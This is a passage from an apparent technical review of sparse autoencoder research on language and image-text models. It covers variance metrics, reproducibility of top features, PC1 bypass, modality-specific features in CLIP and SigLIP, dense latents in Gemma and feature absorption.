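In GPT-2, $w_1$ is about 0.970 and content FVU is about 0.139, so total FVU should be 0.030 × 0.139, or about 0.0042. On new text, where $w_1$ was slightly lower, the measured total was 0.0044. The SAE therefore explains 99.6% of the total variance but leaves 14% of the content variance unexplained. The gap is much wider in Qwen, where the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained, which makes content FVU about 890 times total FVU.

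The SAEs do learn something about content. GPT-2's SAE leaves far less of the content unexplained than the best 64 principal components outside PC1, which leave 36% unexplained even when they are chosen separately for each token. But a score of 99.96% gives almost no information about how well an SAE captures differences between ordinary tokens.

The same problem affects some published SAEs. The typical ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 in Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen3-8B. The people who trained Qwen Scope left out extremely long activation vectors. When Delisle and Tan also dropped the longest 0.8% from the test, the ratio fell to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. Other collections have ratios near 1, including OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, which rescale every activation vector to the same length. One of those SAEs has a ratio of 10.9 when measured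 on the original activations.

Scores from different papers can therefore measure very different things. The TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues explain 89% of the variance at the next layer of GPT-2, which is close to Delisle and Tan's 86% for content but far below their 99.6% in total. PC1 was probably much less dominant in Gerasimov and colleagues' data, perhaps because they used longer texts or different preprocessing.

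### BatchTopK and the L1 penalty

BatchTopK doesn't penalize large coefficients either, so it should leave the choice among tiles open. To test this, Delisle and Tan trained several kinds of SAE on eight of the models. They ranked only the 1,500 live features with the highest squared energy, which is why some of the TopK rates differ from those above.

| Model | TopK, top 50 | BatchTopK, top 50 | BatchTopK, whole dictionary | ReLU with L1, top 50 |
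|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 56.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 42.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 70.5% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 62.1% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0% | 18.0% | 67.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0% | 9.5% | 44.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 60.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 61.5% | 95.0% |

BatchTopK does a little better than TopK in most models, but in all six where PC1 holds at least 93% of the variance, its top features recur less often than its dictionary as a whole. In a repeat with five seeds per model, the recurrence rates for the top 50 features in those six ranged from 15% to 59%. JumpReLU behaves much like BatchTopK. Only ReLU with an L1 penalty has highly reproducible top features in every model.

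ReLU and TopK SAEs differ in more than the penalty, so Delisle and Tan also added a small penalty, $\beta \sum_i z_i$, to ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2. With $\beta = 0.3$, the sharing rate of the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and content FVU stayed at 0.139. This is strong evidence that the freedom to use large coefficients causes the disagreement between runs.

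With the penalty, the number of features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 grew from 65 to about 1,300, although the two-feature example suggests that a single aligned feature would replace the tiles. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred, up from 3%, because their sideways parts had come to agree across runs. The tiles may have persisted because one feature can represent some content and a little of PC1 at once with a smaller coefficient than two separate features would need in total.

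Starting one feature exactly along PC1, with no penalty, cut the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 from 65 to one and raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 5.5% to 68%. But removing the tiles this way made the SAE worse. Content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and about a quarter of the live features were lost.

### BatchTopK on DINOv2

Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in the large versions of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, but not in a third, MAE. These activations occur on image patches whose position varies.

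Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs on patches from the base version of DINOv2, where PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance. Content FVU was 0.343, about 26 times the total FVU of 0.013. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that can hold massive activations in place of the patches, PC1 held only 4% of the variance. Total and content FVU were almost equal there, at 0.428 and 0.441. Total FVU makes the SAEs for the ordinary model look more than 30 times better, but their content FVU is only about a fifth lower.

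Delisle and Tan didn't rank the DINOv2 features by importance, so it is unclear whether the strongest ones fail to recur there too.

### Removing PC1 or leaving its features out of the ranking

Besides the L1 penalty, there are two ways to keep PC1 from dominating the results. PC1 bypass handles that direction outside the SAE. Delisle and Tan subtract the average $\mu$ and the PC1 component from each activation vector, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to its output. If $v_1$ is the direction of PC1 with length 1, the reconstruction is

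$$\hat{x} = \mu + b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \big(v_1 \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\, v_1$$

The language model still receives the signal it needs for attention sinks, but no feature has to represent it.

Post-hoc exclusion works on an existing SAE without retraining or altering it. It drops every feature with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of live features. The table's last two columns show how much bypass reduces content FVU and the rise in the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction.

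| Model | Top 50, standard | Top 50, post-hoc exclusion | Top 50, bypass | Less content error | Less damage to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
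| Pythia-160M | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Exclusion is about as good as bypass for choosing reproducible features, and it takes much less compute. Bypass also improves the SAE, but the gain in content reconstruction is small except in Qwen. Part of the gain comes from the extra coefficient that bypass uses for PC1. When Delisle and Tan lowered $k$ to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

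Bypass also raised the number of live features in Qwen from 5,098 to 7,638. Simon and colleagues had shown that a dominant average vector can leave features dead from the start. The extra dead features in the standard SAE must have another cause, because Delisle and Tan subtract the average there too.

Both methods select features with much smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, removing one of the original top 50 features raises the loss by 0.097 nats on average, compared with 0.013 after exclusion and 0.014 with bypass. Most of that larger increase came from broken cancellation, so the smaller numbers are probably a fairer estimate of what single features contribute.

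The L1 penalty has one advantage over both, since on GPT-2 it raised the sharing rate of the whole dictionary from 46% to 57%, while bypass left it at 44%. But its strength has to be chosen carefully. In another GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings, the same $\beta$ of 0.3 left an average of only 0.05 active features per token, and the SAE explained none of the content.

Leaving the longest activation vectors out of training is riskier. On GPT-2, it gave good reconstructions of ordinary tokens but an FVU of 3.5 over all tokens, which is worse than always predicting the average.

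### Effects on descriptions, probes and steering

If tiles exist only to rebuild PC1, they should be hard to describe. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe the 100 most important features and another judge which texts activate them. They scored the judge by AUROC, the chance that it ranks an activating text above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. In GPT-2, the score was 0.470 for standard SAEs and 0.727 with bypass. Randomly chosen features from the standard SAE scored 0.753, so its most important features were much harder to describe than its typical ones.

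The size of this gain depends on the judge. When the two language models swapped roles, the GPT-2 scores were 0.665 and 0.715. Bypass raised the scores in all five tested models that had severe inversions, whichever model wrote the descriptions, but it lowered them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

With 20 features per probe, average sparse probing accuracy on four text classification tasks differed by less than one percentage point between standard and bypass SAEs in every model. This is expected, because sparse probing selects features by how well they predict the label, not by ablation importance, and PC1 is of little use for predicting the label. In GPT-2, a classifier scored 80.0% with or without PC1 in its input, and 38% with PC1 alone.

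Importance rankings matter more for steering, or changing a model's output by editing its features. Delisle and Tan took sentences in which the verb should be "is" and copied in the coefficients of five features from a version with a plural subject. For each ranking, they picked the five features from its top 50. An edit succeeded if it made the model switch to "are", and if copying from a sentence that changed only a noun other than the subject did not.

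| Model | Standard | Post-hoc exclusion | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The corrected rankings therefore contain useful features that the standard ranking misses, but success rates were still low in two of the three affected models. Doubling the size of the edit raised them to between 30% and 73%. Editing one feature worked nearly as well as editing five, so a single feature seems to account for most of the effect. When Delisle and Tan replaced the selected features with their matches from another run, success rates changed by less than one percentage point. On a second task, choosing the right person's name, the corrected rankings helped on GPT-2 but made little difference elsewhere.

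### How much depends on the ablation method

Setting a coefficient to zero is an unusual intervention if the feature normally has a large, constant value on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan therefore tried replacing each positive coefficient with another positive value that the same feature takes elsewhere. This swap would barely change a feature that always fires at nearly the same strength on first tokens, so that feature would drop out of the ranking. With this method, the sharing rate of the top 50 in GPT-2 was 83% without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, it was only 27.5%, compared with 95.5% with bypass.

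For GPT-2, changing how the loss is averaged has almost the same effect. When Delisle and Tan excluded the prediction at the first token from the ranking, the sharing rate of the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. The low rate therefore depends heavily on one prediction per text, although the problem is more widespread in models whose PC1 stays dominant on later tokens.

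The contrast with Gemma also depends on how importance is measured. Delisle and Tan estimated it from gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each coefficient. Ranked this way, the top 50 features in Gemma-2-9B had a sharing rate of 16%, well below the dictionary's 58%, and bypass raised it only to 46.5%. Gemma's most important features are therefore reproducible when researchers rank them by the effect of removing them, but not when they use gradients.

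PC1 explains little of the disagreement between runs across the rest of the dictionary. With or without bypass, between 44% and 68% of all live features recur in another run, and bypass slightly lowers this share in several models. Some of the disagreement may come from limited data, since Delisle and Tan drew about 82 million training examples from only 5 million activation vectors.

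## What the strongest features encode in CLIP, SigLIP and Gemma

In GPT-2, the features that rank highest under ablation mostly reconstruct a background direction that has little to do with the text. Some of SigLIP 2's strongest features have clear subjects, such as "red" and "two women", but image-text models also have a background signal. Their image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, a separation between input types known as the modality gap. A feature can therefore have a large share of the activation because it marks an embedding as an image or a caption, regardless of its content.

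### Features that fire on one type of input

Papadimitriou and colleagues give each feature a modality score, which compares its mean activation on images with its mean activation on text:

$$m_i = \frac{E_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{E_{\text{image}}[z_i] + E_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one that is equally active on both scores ½. In all four models, most scores lie near 0 or 1, with a smaller group around ½. Weighting each feature by its mean activation makes the middle group almost disappear, so nearly all the activation belongs to features that fire on only one modality.

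The features may still encode more than "image" or "text". To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier. They projected embeddings onto the direction and measured how well the result separated images from captions. An accuracy near 1 means the direction itself marks the modality, and an accuracy of 0.5 means it carries no information about modality.

Many of the strongest features carry the background signal, with an accuracy close to 1. But a substantial number of features, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, had an accuracy close to 0.5, and together they accounted for a significant amount of the activation.

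### How a cutoff makes a feature one-sided

A feature can fire only on images even though its direction barely separates images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step that sets small scores to zero. If images tend to score slightly higher on the feature than captions do, the images may pass the cutoff while the captions fall below it.

Suppose 5% of photographs and 5% of captions involve something red. The red photographs score 0.30 on a feature for red, the red captions score 0.24, and everything else scores about zero. With a cutoff of 0.27, the feature fires on every red photograph and on no caption, so its modality score is 1.

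The same direction is nearly useless for telling photographs from captions. The best rule, which labels everything above 0.27 a photograph and everything else a caption, correctly labels all the captions but only 5% of the photographs, for an accuracy of 52.5%.

With a cutoff of 0.20, the feature would also fire on the red captions, and its modality score would fall to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.24), or about 0.56. The score therefore depends on how many features can be active in the SAE, as well as on the image-text model. At the higher cutoff, the SAE must represent the red in a caption with another feature or leave it out.

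### Links between image features and text features

If nearly every strong feature fires on one modality, something else has to explain how the model matches a photograph with its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that pairs of features do this, and measure each pair with a bridge score:

$$B_{ij} = E\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average is over photographs paired with their captions. The score is high if feature $i$ tends to be active on the photograph when feature $j$ is active on its caption, and the two features have similar directions. In CLIP, for example, a text feature for bananas has high scores with image features for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas.

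In an SAE without a decoder bias, the bridge scores add up to the average dot product between the reconstructions of a photograph and its caption. Each score therefore measures how much one pair of features contributes to that average.

But part of that similarity is the same for every photograph and caption, so it can't help the model choose the right caption. Suppose one feature fires on every photograph and another on every caption, both with a coefficient of 0.7, and their directions have a cosine of 0.1. Their bridge score is 0.049. Two surfboard features that fire together on 1% of photograph-caption pairs, with coefficients of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.6, have a bridge score of 0.00054. The first pair of features scores about 90 times as high, although only the surfboard pair helps the model choose the right caption.

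### Training on matching pairs

Dhimoïla and colleagues reach a different picture by changing how the SAE learns. They assume that a concept common to images and text should have the same squared energy in both:

$$E_{\text{image}}[z_i^2] = E_{\text{text}}[z_i^2]$$

They call this the Iso-Energy assumption. Equal energy is only a necessary condition, since a feature that fired on photographs of cats and equally strongly on captions about tax would also satisfy it. Their training loss is stricter because it compares the coefficients of each image with those of its own caption:

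$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 - \beta \cos\big(z^{\text{image}}, z^{\text{text}}\big)$$

The second term lowers the loss when matching images and captions activate the same features in similar proportions. It works only within a narrow range of $\beta$. In CLIP, values below 0.0001 had almost no effect, while values above 0.001 always produced features that fire on every input, which raise the similarity without describing anything.

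The SAE uses matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time, up to a total of 20 per embedding in the main experiments. Coefficients can be negative, so positive and negative values could cancel in a plain average, which averaging their squares avoids.

The loss favours features that fire on both modalities, so finding more of them is unsurprising. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore tested the method on artificial embeddings with known features. They measured matching accuracy, the average cosine between the activity of each true feature and that of its learned counterpart. A perfect score is 1.

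| Artificial data | Standard SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each common concept has practically the same direction in both modalities | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Each common concept has different directions | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The extra term helped when the assumption held and did little harm when it failed. All the SAEs explained at least 99% of the variance, so reconstruction did not reveal that the standard SAE had missed the true features when the assumption held. Even the aligned SAE's 0.52 is far from full recovery, which is a reason for caution about the features it finds in real models.

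### Offsets with a little content

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both kinds of SAE on their six image-text models, using a million captioned web images from the LAION dataset. In the aligned SAEs, most features fire on both images and text and have moderate squared energy. The exceptions include the few very high-energy features that act like fixed offsets for images or for text.

Within each modality, these offset features are nearly copies of one another. The features that fire on text have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.96. No two of them fire on the same caption, and together they fire on 46% of all inputs. Since half of the inputs are captions, about 92% of captions activate one of them.

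Some of these features still have recognisable subjects, such as news for text or logos for images. If each direction in the text group is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, an average cosine of 0.96 means that the shared part makes up about 96% of each direction's squared length. A description based on the captions that most activate the news feature would cover the small part that distinguishes it from the rest of the group, so it could be accurate without explaining the feature's high energy.

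### Removing the single-modality features

Dhimoïla and colleagues set all the single-modality features to zero, even weak ones, to see what the whole group contributed. They then tested whether a model could still pick the correct match out of 256 images or captions and classify ImageNet photographs from class names. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after removal. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and "L" marks a larger model.

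| Model | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.882 → 0.760 | 0.534 → 0.430 | 0.350 → 0.340 |
| CLIP-L | 0.909 → 0.891 | 0.566 → 0.536 | 0.472 → 0.477 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.952 → 0.933 | 0.617 → 0.575 | 0.400 → 0.401 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.964 → 0.964 | 0.678 → 0.633 | 0.504 → 0.524 |
| SigLIP | 0.907 → 0.901 | 0.636 → 0.581 | 0.466 → 0.481 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.307 → 0.313 | 0.636 → 0.600 | 0.448 → 0.460 |

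Outside CLIP, the losses on LAION are small for features with so much energy, and ImageNet accuracy mostly rises. But on COCO every model loses between 3 and 10 percentage points, so the paper's claim that removal does no harm is too strong. SigLIP 2's result on LAION is also hard to interpret because its original embeddings score only 0.36, compared with 0.96 for SigLIP. Something about the data or the setup may not suit the model.

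Subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding, and the average caption embedding from every caption embedding, removes only the offsets. CLIP then scores 0.551 on COCO and SigLIP 2 scores 0.628, both well above their scores after feature removal. At least some of the removed features therefore seem to carry content that helps match images with captions.

The modality gap includes more than the difference between the average image and caption embeddings. After subtracting these averages from CLIP's embeddings, Dhimoïla and colleagues could still tell captions from images 99% of the time by their distance to nearby images. After removing the single-modality features, they could do so only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

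### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers find that the very strongest features each belong to one modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the matching of images with text to links between image features and text features, but Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute it to single features that fire on both images and text.

Dhimoïla and colleagues compare the two accounts with a ratio, $\rho$. It divides the total bridge score of pairs that include at least one two-modality feature by the total for pairs of single-modality features. They count a feature as two-modality if images supply between 5% and 95% of its squared energy. They report that the exact limits matter little because most features lie near 0%, 50% or 100%.

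The aligned SAE raises $\rho$ in every model. In CLIP it rises from 0.33 to 4.23, and in the other five models it grows by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, so the paper's claim of a more than tenfold increase across models holds only for CLIP. In SigLIP 2, $\rho$ reaches 1.48, and pairs of single-modality features still account for about 40% of the total bridge score.

CLIP shows most clearly how far the choice of SAE could explain the disagreement, because Dhimoïla and colleagues also trained BatchTopK SAEs on it. Their smaller dictionaries have 8 features per embedding dimension and 20 active features, and the larger ones have 64 per dimension and 50 active. The last column shows how much the share of correct matches drops after removing single-modality features.

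| SAE on CLIP | Variance explained | $\rho$ | Drop in matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, smaller | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Matching pursuit, smaller | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Aligned matching pursuit, smaller | 0.84 | 4.23 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK, larger | 0.84 | 2.71 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit, larger | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Aligned matching pursuit, larger | 0.92 | 2.69 | 0.05 |

The standard matching-pursuit SAE has the lowest $\rho$ and the largest drop at both sizes, so the alignment term works partly by correcting a weakness of that design. In the larger dictionaries, BatchTopK has practically the same $\rho$ as the aligned SAE without using matching pairs. The cutoff may contribute, because allowing 50 active features instead of 20 lets weaker scores through. But the dictionary also grew, and in ordinary TopK SAEs the ratio fell slightly between the same two settings, from 1.98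 to 1.77.

The near-identical offset features probably also depend on which SAE is used. Matching pursuit doesn't discourage features with almost the same direction, and the closest two in its CLIP dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The highest in the smaller BatchTopK dictionary is 0.55, so BatchTopK must represent the offsets in some other way.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trace another reason for the split to the image-text models themselves. They trained separate SAEs on image embeddings and text embeddings, then looked for image and text features that tend to be active on matching images and texts. In CLIP, the coefficients of an image feature and a text feature that both respond to baseball have a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between the features' directions is only 0.58. The directions usually differed even among feature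 pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, in both CLIP and SigLIP 2.

Because the cosine between the two directions is 0.58, a single baseball feature halfway between them would miss 21% of the squared length of the baseball component in each modality, while two separate features would miss none of it. Lee and colleagues prove that when concepts are very rare and the dictionary has room for both directions, reconstruction error alone favours two features. The standard training loss would then split a concept between modalities even though the image-text model treats it as one.

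Some of the difference in direction could come from the SAEs themselves, because two SAEs trained on the same embeddings also learn somewhat different directions. The image-text comparison therefore needs a baseline from pairs of SAEs trained on the same modality. If the account is right, forcing one feature to serve both modalities should make reconstruction worse. In CLIP, the aligned SAE's squared error was 16% higher than the standard SAE's, but in SigLIP 2 the two errors were the same to three decimal places.

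The single-modality split in the first paper therefore results partly from BatchTopK's cutoff and the size of the dictionary. The two papers also used different data (COCO and LAION) and different measures of energy, so the SAE may not explain all of the remaining difference. The removal test is better evidence than $\rho$ of which features match images with text, because $\rho$ includes the constant similarity between offsets. In the standard SAE for SigLIP, for instance, pairs of single-modality features account for about 42% of the total bridge score, yet removing all single-modality features lowers the share of correct matches by only 0.023.

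### Features that are active on much of the text

Language models process only text, but their SAEs also contain a small group of features that are active much more often than the rest. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and examines such features mainly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Based on its figures, about 105 features, or 0.6% of the dictionary, are dense at layer 25, near the end of the model. At least ten of them must therefore be active on an average token.

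Some researchers had suspected that dense features are by-products of SAE training and had tried to suppress them. The paper tests this by removing the subspace spanned by the dense features from layer 25's activations, then training a new SAE on what remains. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect. The result was the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

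This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in Gemma's activations. It doesn't show that they are meaningful, because a constant offset would give the same result. If an SAE used a few features to represent an offset, removing their directions would also remove the offset, and nothing would lead a new SAE to learn those features again.

Most dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The paper scores each feature by comparing it with every other feature. For each pair, it multiplies the cosine between their encoder patterns by the cosine between their decoder directions, and the feature's score is the highest product. Two exactly opposite features score 1, because both cosines are −1. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

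Such a pair represents a quantity that can be positive or negative, with one feature for each sign. The two features mostly fire on different tokens because their encoder patterns are also opposite. In contrast, the cancelling features that rebuild PC1 in other models fire together, which distorts the ranking.

The paper assigns dense features to six roles. Position features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. The sentence and paragraph features are prominent before layer 10. Another group in the early layers separates nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

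In the last layers, many dense features affect the output directly. Some raise or lower the chance of every next token that begins with a certain letter. For one such feature, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens begin with R. These alphabet features make up a fifth of the dense features at layer 25.

Another 40% at that layer lie partly in directions that have almost no direct influence on which token comes next, but they can still affect how certain the prediction is. Gemma rescales each activation vector before making its prediction, so a large component in an unused direction shrinks all the others and makes the prediction less certain. Removing one pair of these features made Gemma's predictions more certain, and much of this effect disappeared when the researchers kept the rescaling fixed. Removing other features in the group had little effect.

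The features that come closest to representing a subject are pairs in the middle layers whose meaning changes from text to text. In one text, the first feature of a pair fires on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two fire on healthcare and on a press conference.

The researchers had Gemma continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one feature or the other in a pair. A second language model then judged which feature's example passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These features seem to indicate which of two topics is current, without representing any particular topic. The researchers acknowledge that the features might instead represent something general that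 is hard to describe.

The sixth role belongs to a pair of features that mostly reconstructs PC1 and usually has no clear description. Together, the six roles cover less than half of the dense features, and the boundaries between them depend on chosen cutoffs, such as a rank correlation of 0.4 for position. The individual directions may also be somewhat arbitrary, because features that are active so often are under little pressure to be sparse. An SAE can therefore mix two of them and reconstruct the activations equally well.

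### How much of the activation is background

By a rough calculation, the offsets could account for about 55% of the squared length of a typical SigLIP 2 embedding. Every embedding has length 1, and on COCO the average image embedding and the average caption embedding are 1.05 apart. If these two averages are equally long and at right angles, each has a squared length of 1.05²/2, or about 0.55.

Suppose one feature supplies the offset with a coefficient of about 0.74, and 19 features at right angles supply the rest with coefficients of about 0.15 each. The offset feature would then account for about 20% of the mean activation but 55% of the squared energy. If four features at right angles supplied the offset instead, their share of the mean activation would be about 36%.

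By this estimate, the offsets are too small to explain why almost all of SigLIP 2's activation belongs to single-modality features. Most of that activation probably comes from features that represent content, such as red things in photographs, but are active in only one modality. So a high mean activation is moderately good evidence that a feature represents something common in the images or captions. High squared energy is weaker evidence, because that measure gives the offsets more weight.

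Measuring how much a feature's coefficient varies within one modality separates the two cases better than looking at the images or captions that most activate it, which isn't reliable, as the news and logo features show. An offset feature that fires at nearly the same strength on every caption has almost no variance, whereas a feature for red varies a great deal. This check would miss an offset that the SAE divides among several near-copies, because each copy switches on and off. To catch it, features with nearly the same direction would have to be counted as one.

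The check would not be enough for Gemma. Its position and first-letter features vary constantly from token to token and help the model predict the next token, but they carry almost no information about the subject of the text. A feature in Gemma can therefore have a high share because it matters to the model's computation, even if it doesn't represent a topic.

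## How one concept spreads over several features

Some of Gemma's features respond to tokens that begin with a particular letter. They are useful for testing whether one feature can stand for one concept, because it is clear which tokens begin with a given letter, such as S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *A is for Absorption* and found features that respond to most tokens with the right first letter but, for no apparent reason, not to others.

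### The S feature that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked it for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the activations at that word and picked the feature whose encoder pattern was most similar to the probe. In every Gemma Scope SAE, these features classified first letters worse than the probes did, so the activations contain information that the single features don't capture.

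In one SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 features, the best feature for S had an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but another feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, does. This second feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the best feature's cosine. But its coefficient is about five times as large, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the best feature would.

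Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced Gemma's preference for S as the answer. When the researchers first took the S component out of its direction, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The "short" feature therefore supplies the information that "short" begins with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because a specific feature has absorbed part of a general one.

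Absorption is harder to spot than ordinary feature splitting, because the S feature's examples don't reveal that "short" is missing. In ordinary splitting, a general feature divides into narrower ones by a rule that is easy to see. In another SAE, for example, one feature responds to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a second to those that begin with a capital "L". Someone who looks at their examples can see the rule and combine the two.

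### Why absorption needs fewer active features

The toy model for absorption has four perpendicular directions and an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty. When the directions occur independently, the SAE learns one feature for each. When one direction, $s$, occurs only together with another, $g$, as "short" occurs only with "begins with S", the feature for $g$ stops firing whenever $s$ is present, and the feature for $s$ points along $g + s$. An input that contains both directions then needs one active feature instead of two.

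Chanin and colleagues also prove that the L1 penalty favours this solution. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general feature has encoder pattern $g - \delta s$ and direction $g$, and the specific feature has encoder pattern $s$ and direction $s + \delta g$. On the input $g + s$, their coefficients are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$$

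The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the coefficients sum to $2 - \delta$, so more absorption always lowers the penalty. In the proof, the specific direction can be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

BatchTopK limits only the number of active features, so only full absorption makes room for another. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE with 12 directions and $k = 2$. The general direction occurs on 40% of inputs and the specific one on 60% of those, or 24% of all inputs. Each of the other ten occurs independently on 15% of inputs. The SAE again clearly showed absorption.

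BatchTopK absorbs features in this test because $k$ is slightly too small for one feature per direction, which would require 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active features per input. With full absorption, the first two directions need only 0.40 between them, so the total falls to 1.90 and fits the budget. If $k$ were 3, both solutions would fit and reconstruct everything, so the loss would not favor absorption. The test therefore shows that BatchTopK absorbs features when $k$ is too small. This is probably common, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that one layer of Gemma 2 2B needs a $k$ of about 200, well above the values most researchers use.

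### Where the activation goes

Absorption also changes the measures of dominance in the BatchTopK example. If absorption is full and the directions have length 1, as in the table, the specific feature's coefficient rises from 1 to √2.

| Solution | Feature | Firing frequency | Mean activation | Squared energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per direction | General | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One feature per direction | Specific | 24% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
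| Full absorption | General | 16% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Full absorption | Specific | 24% | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The activations and the total squared energy are the same in both solutions, but the general feature's share of that energy falls from 63% to 25%, and the two features swap ranks. Ablation importance changes in the same way, because removing the general feature no longer affects inputs on which it is inactive.

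The feature for a general concept with many specific cases could lose almost all its activation. If features for individual words absorbed 90% of the tokens that begin with S, the S feature would fire on the remaining 10%. The specific features may gain much less than in the toy model. The "short" feature has a cosine of 0.12 with the S direction, so the S component makes up about 1.4% of the squared length of what the feature adds. The feature's energy would therefore be nearly the same without absorption.

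Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the strength of the general direction vary slightly, its feature still fired on inputs with both directions, but with a coefficient of about 0.2 instead of 1. BatchTopK's shared threshold would probably set such a small coefficient to zero. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time, so the hierarchy doesn't have to be strict.

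### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues counted cases of absorption in real SAEs by looking for tokens whose first letter the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features for that letter activated. They counted a token only if one other feature was partly aligned with the probe's direction and had by far the largest ablation effect. This leaves out partial absorption and cases with several absorbing features, so the count is probably an underestimate.

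Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number of L1 and TopK SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more frequent in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features. With more active features, the first-letter features miss fewer tokens but fire on more tokens that don't start with their letter. The measurements stop at layer 17 of Gemma because in later layers the model has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

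The Matryoshka SAE addresses the cause more directly by training its first features to reconstruct each input on their own. A general feature among them therefore has to activate on "short" even if a later, more specific feature also covers it. Sampled-SAE also reduced absorption, but its reconstruction was worse.

Matryoshka SAEs don't solve the wider problem of finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 independent directions with very unequal frequencies. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK SAEs recovered 43%, though all four types explained about 71% of the variance.

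### Combining dictionaries of different sizes

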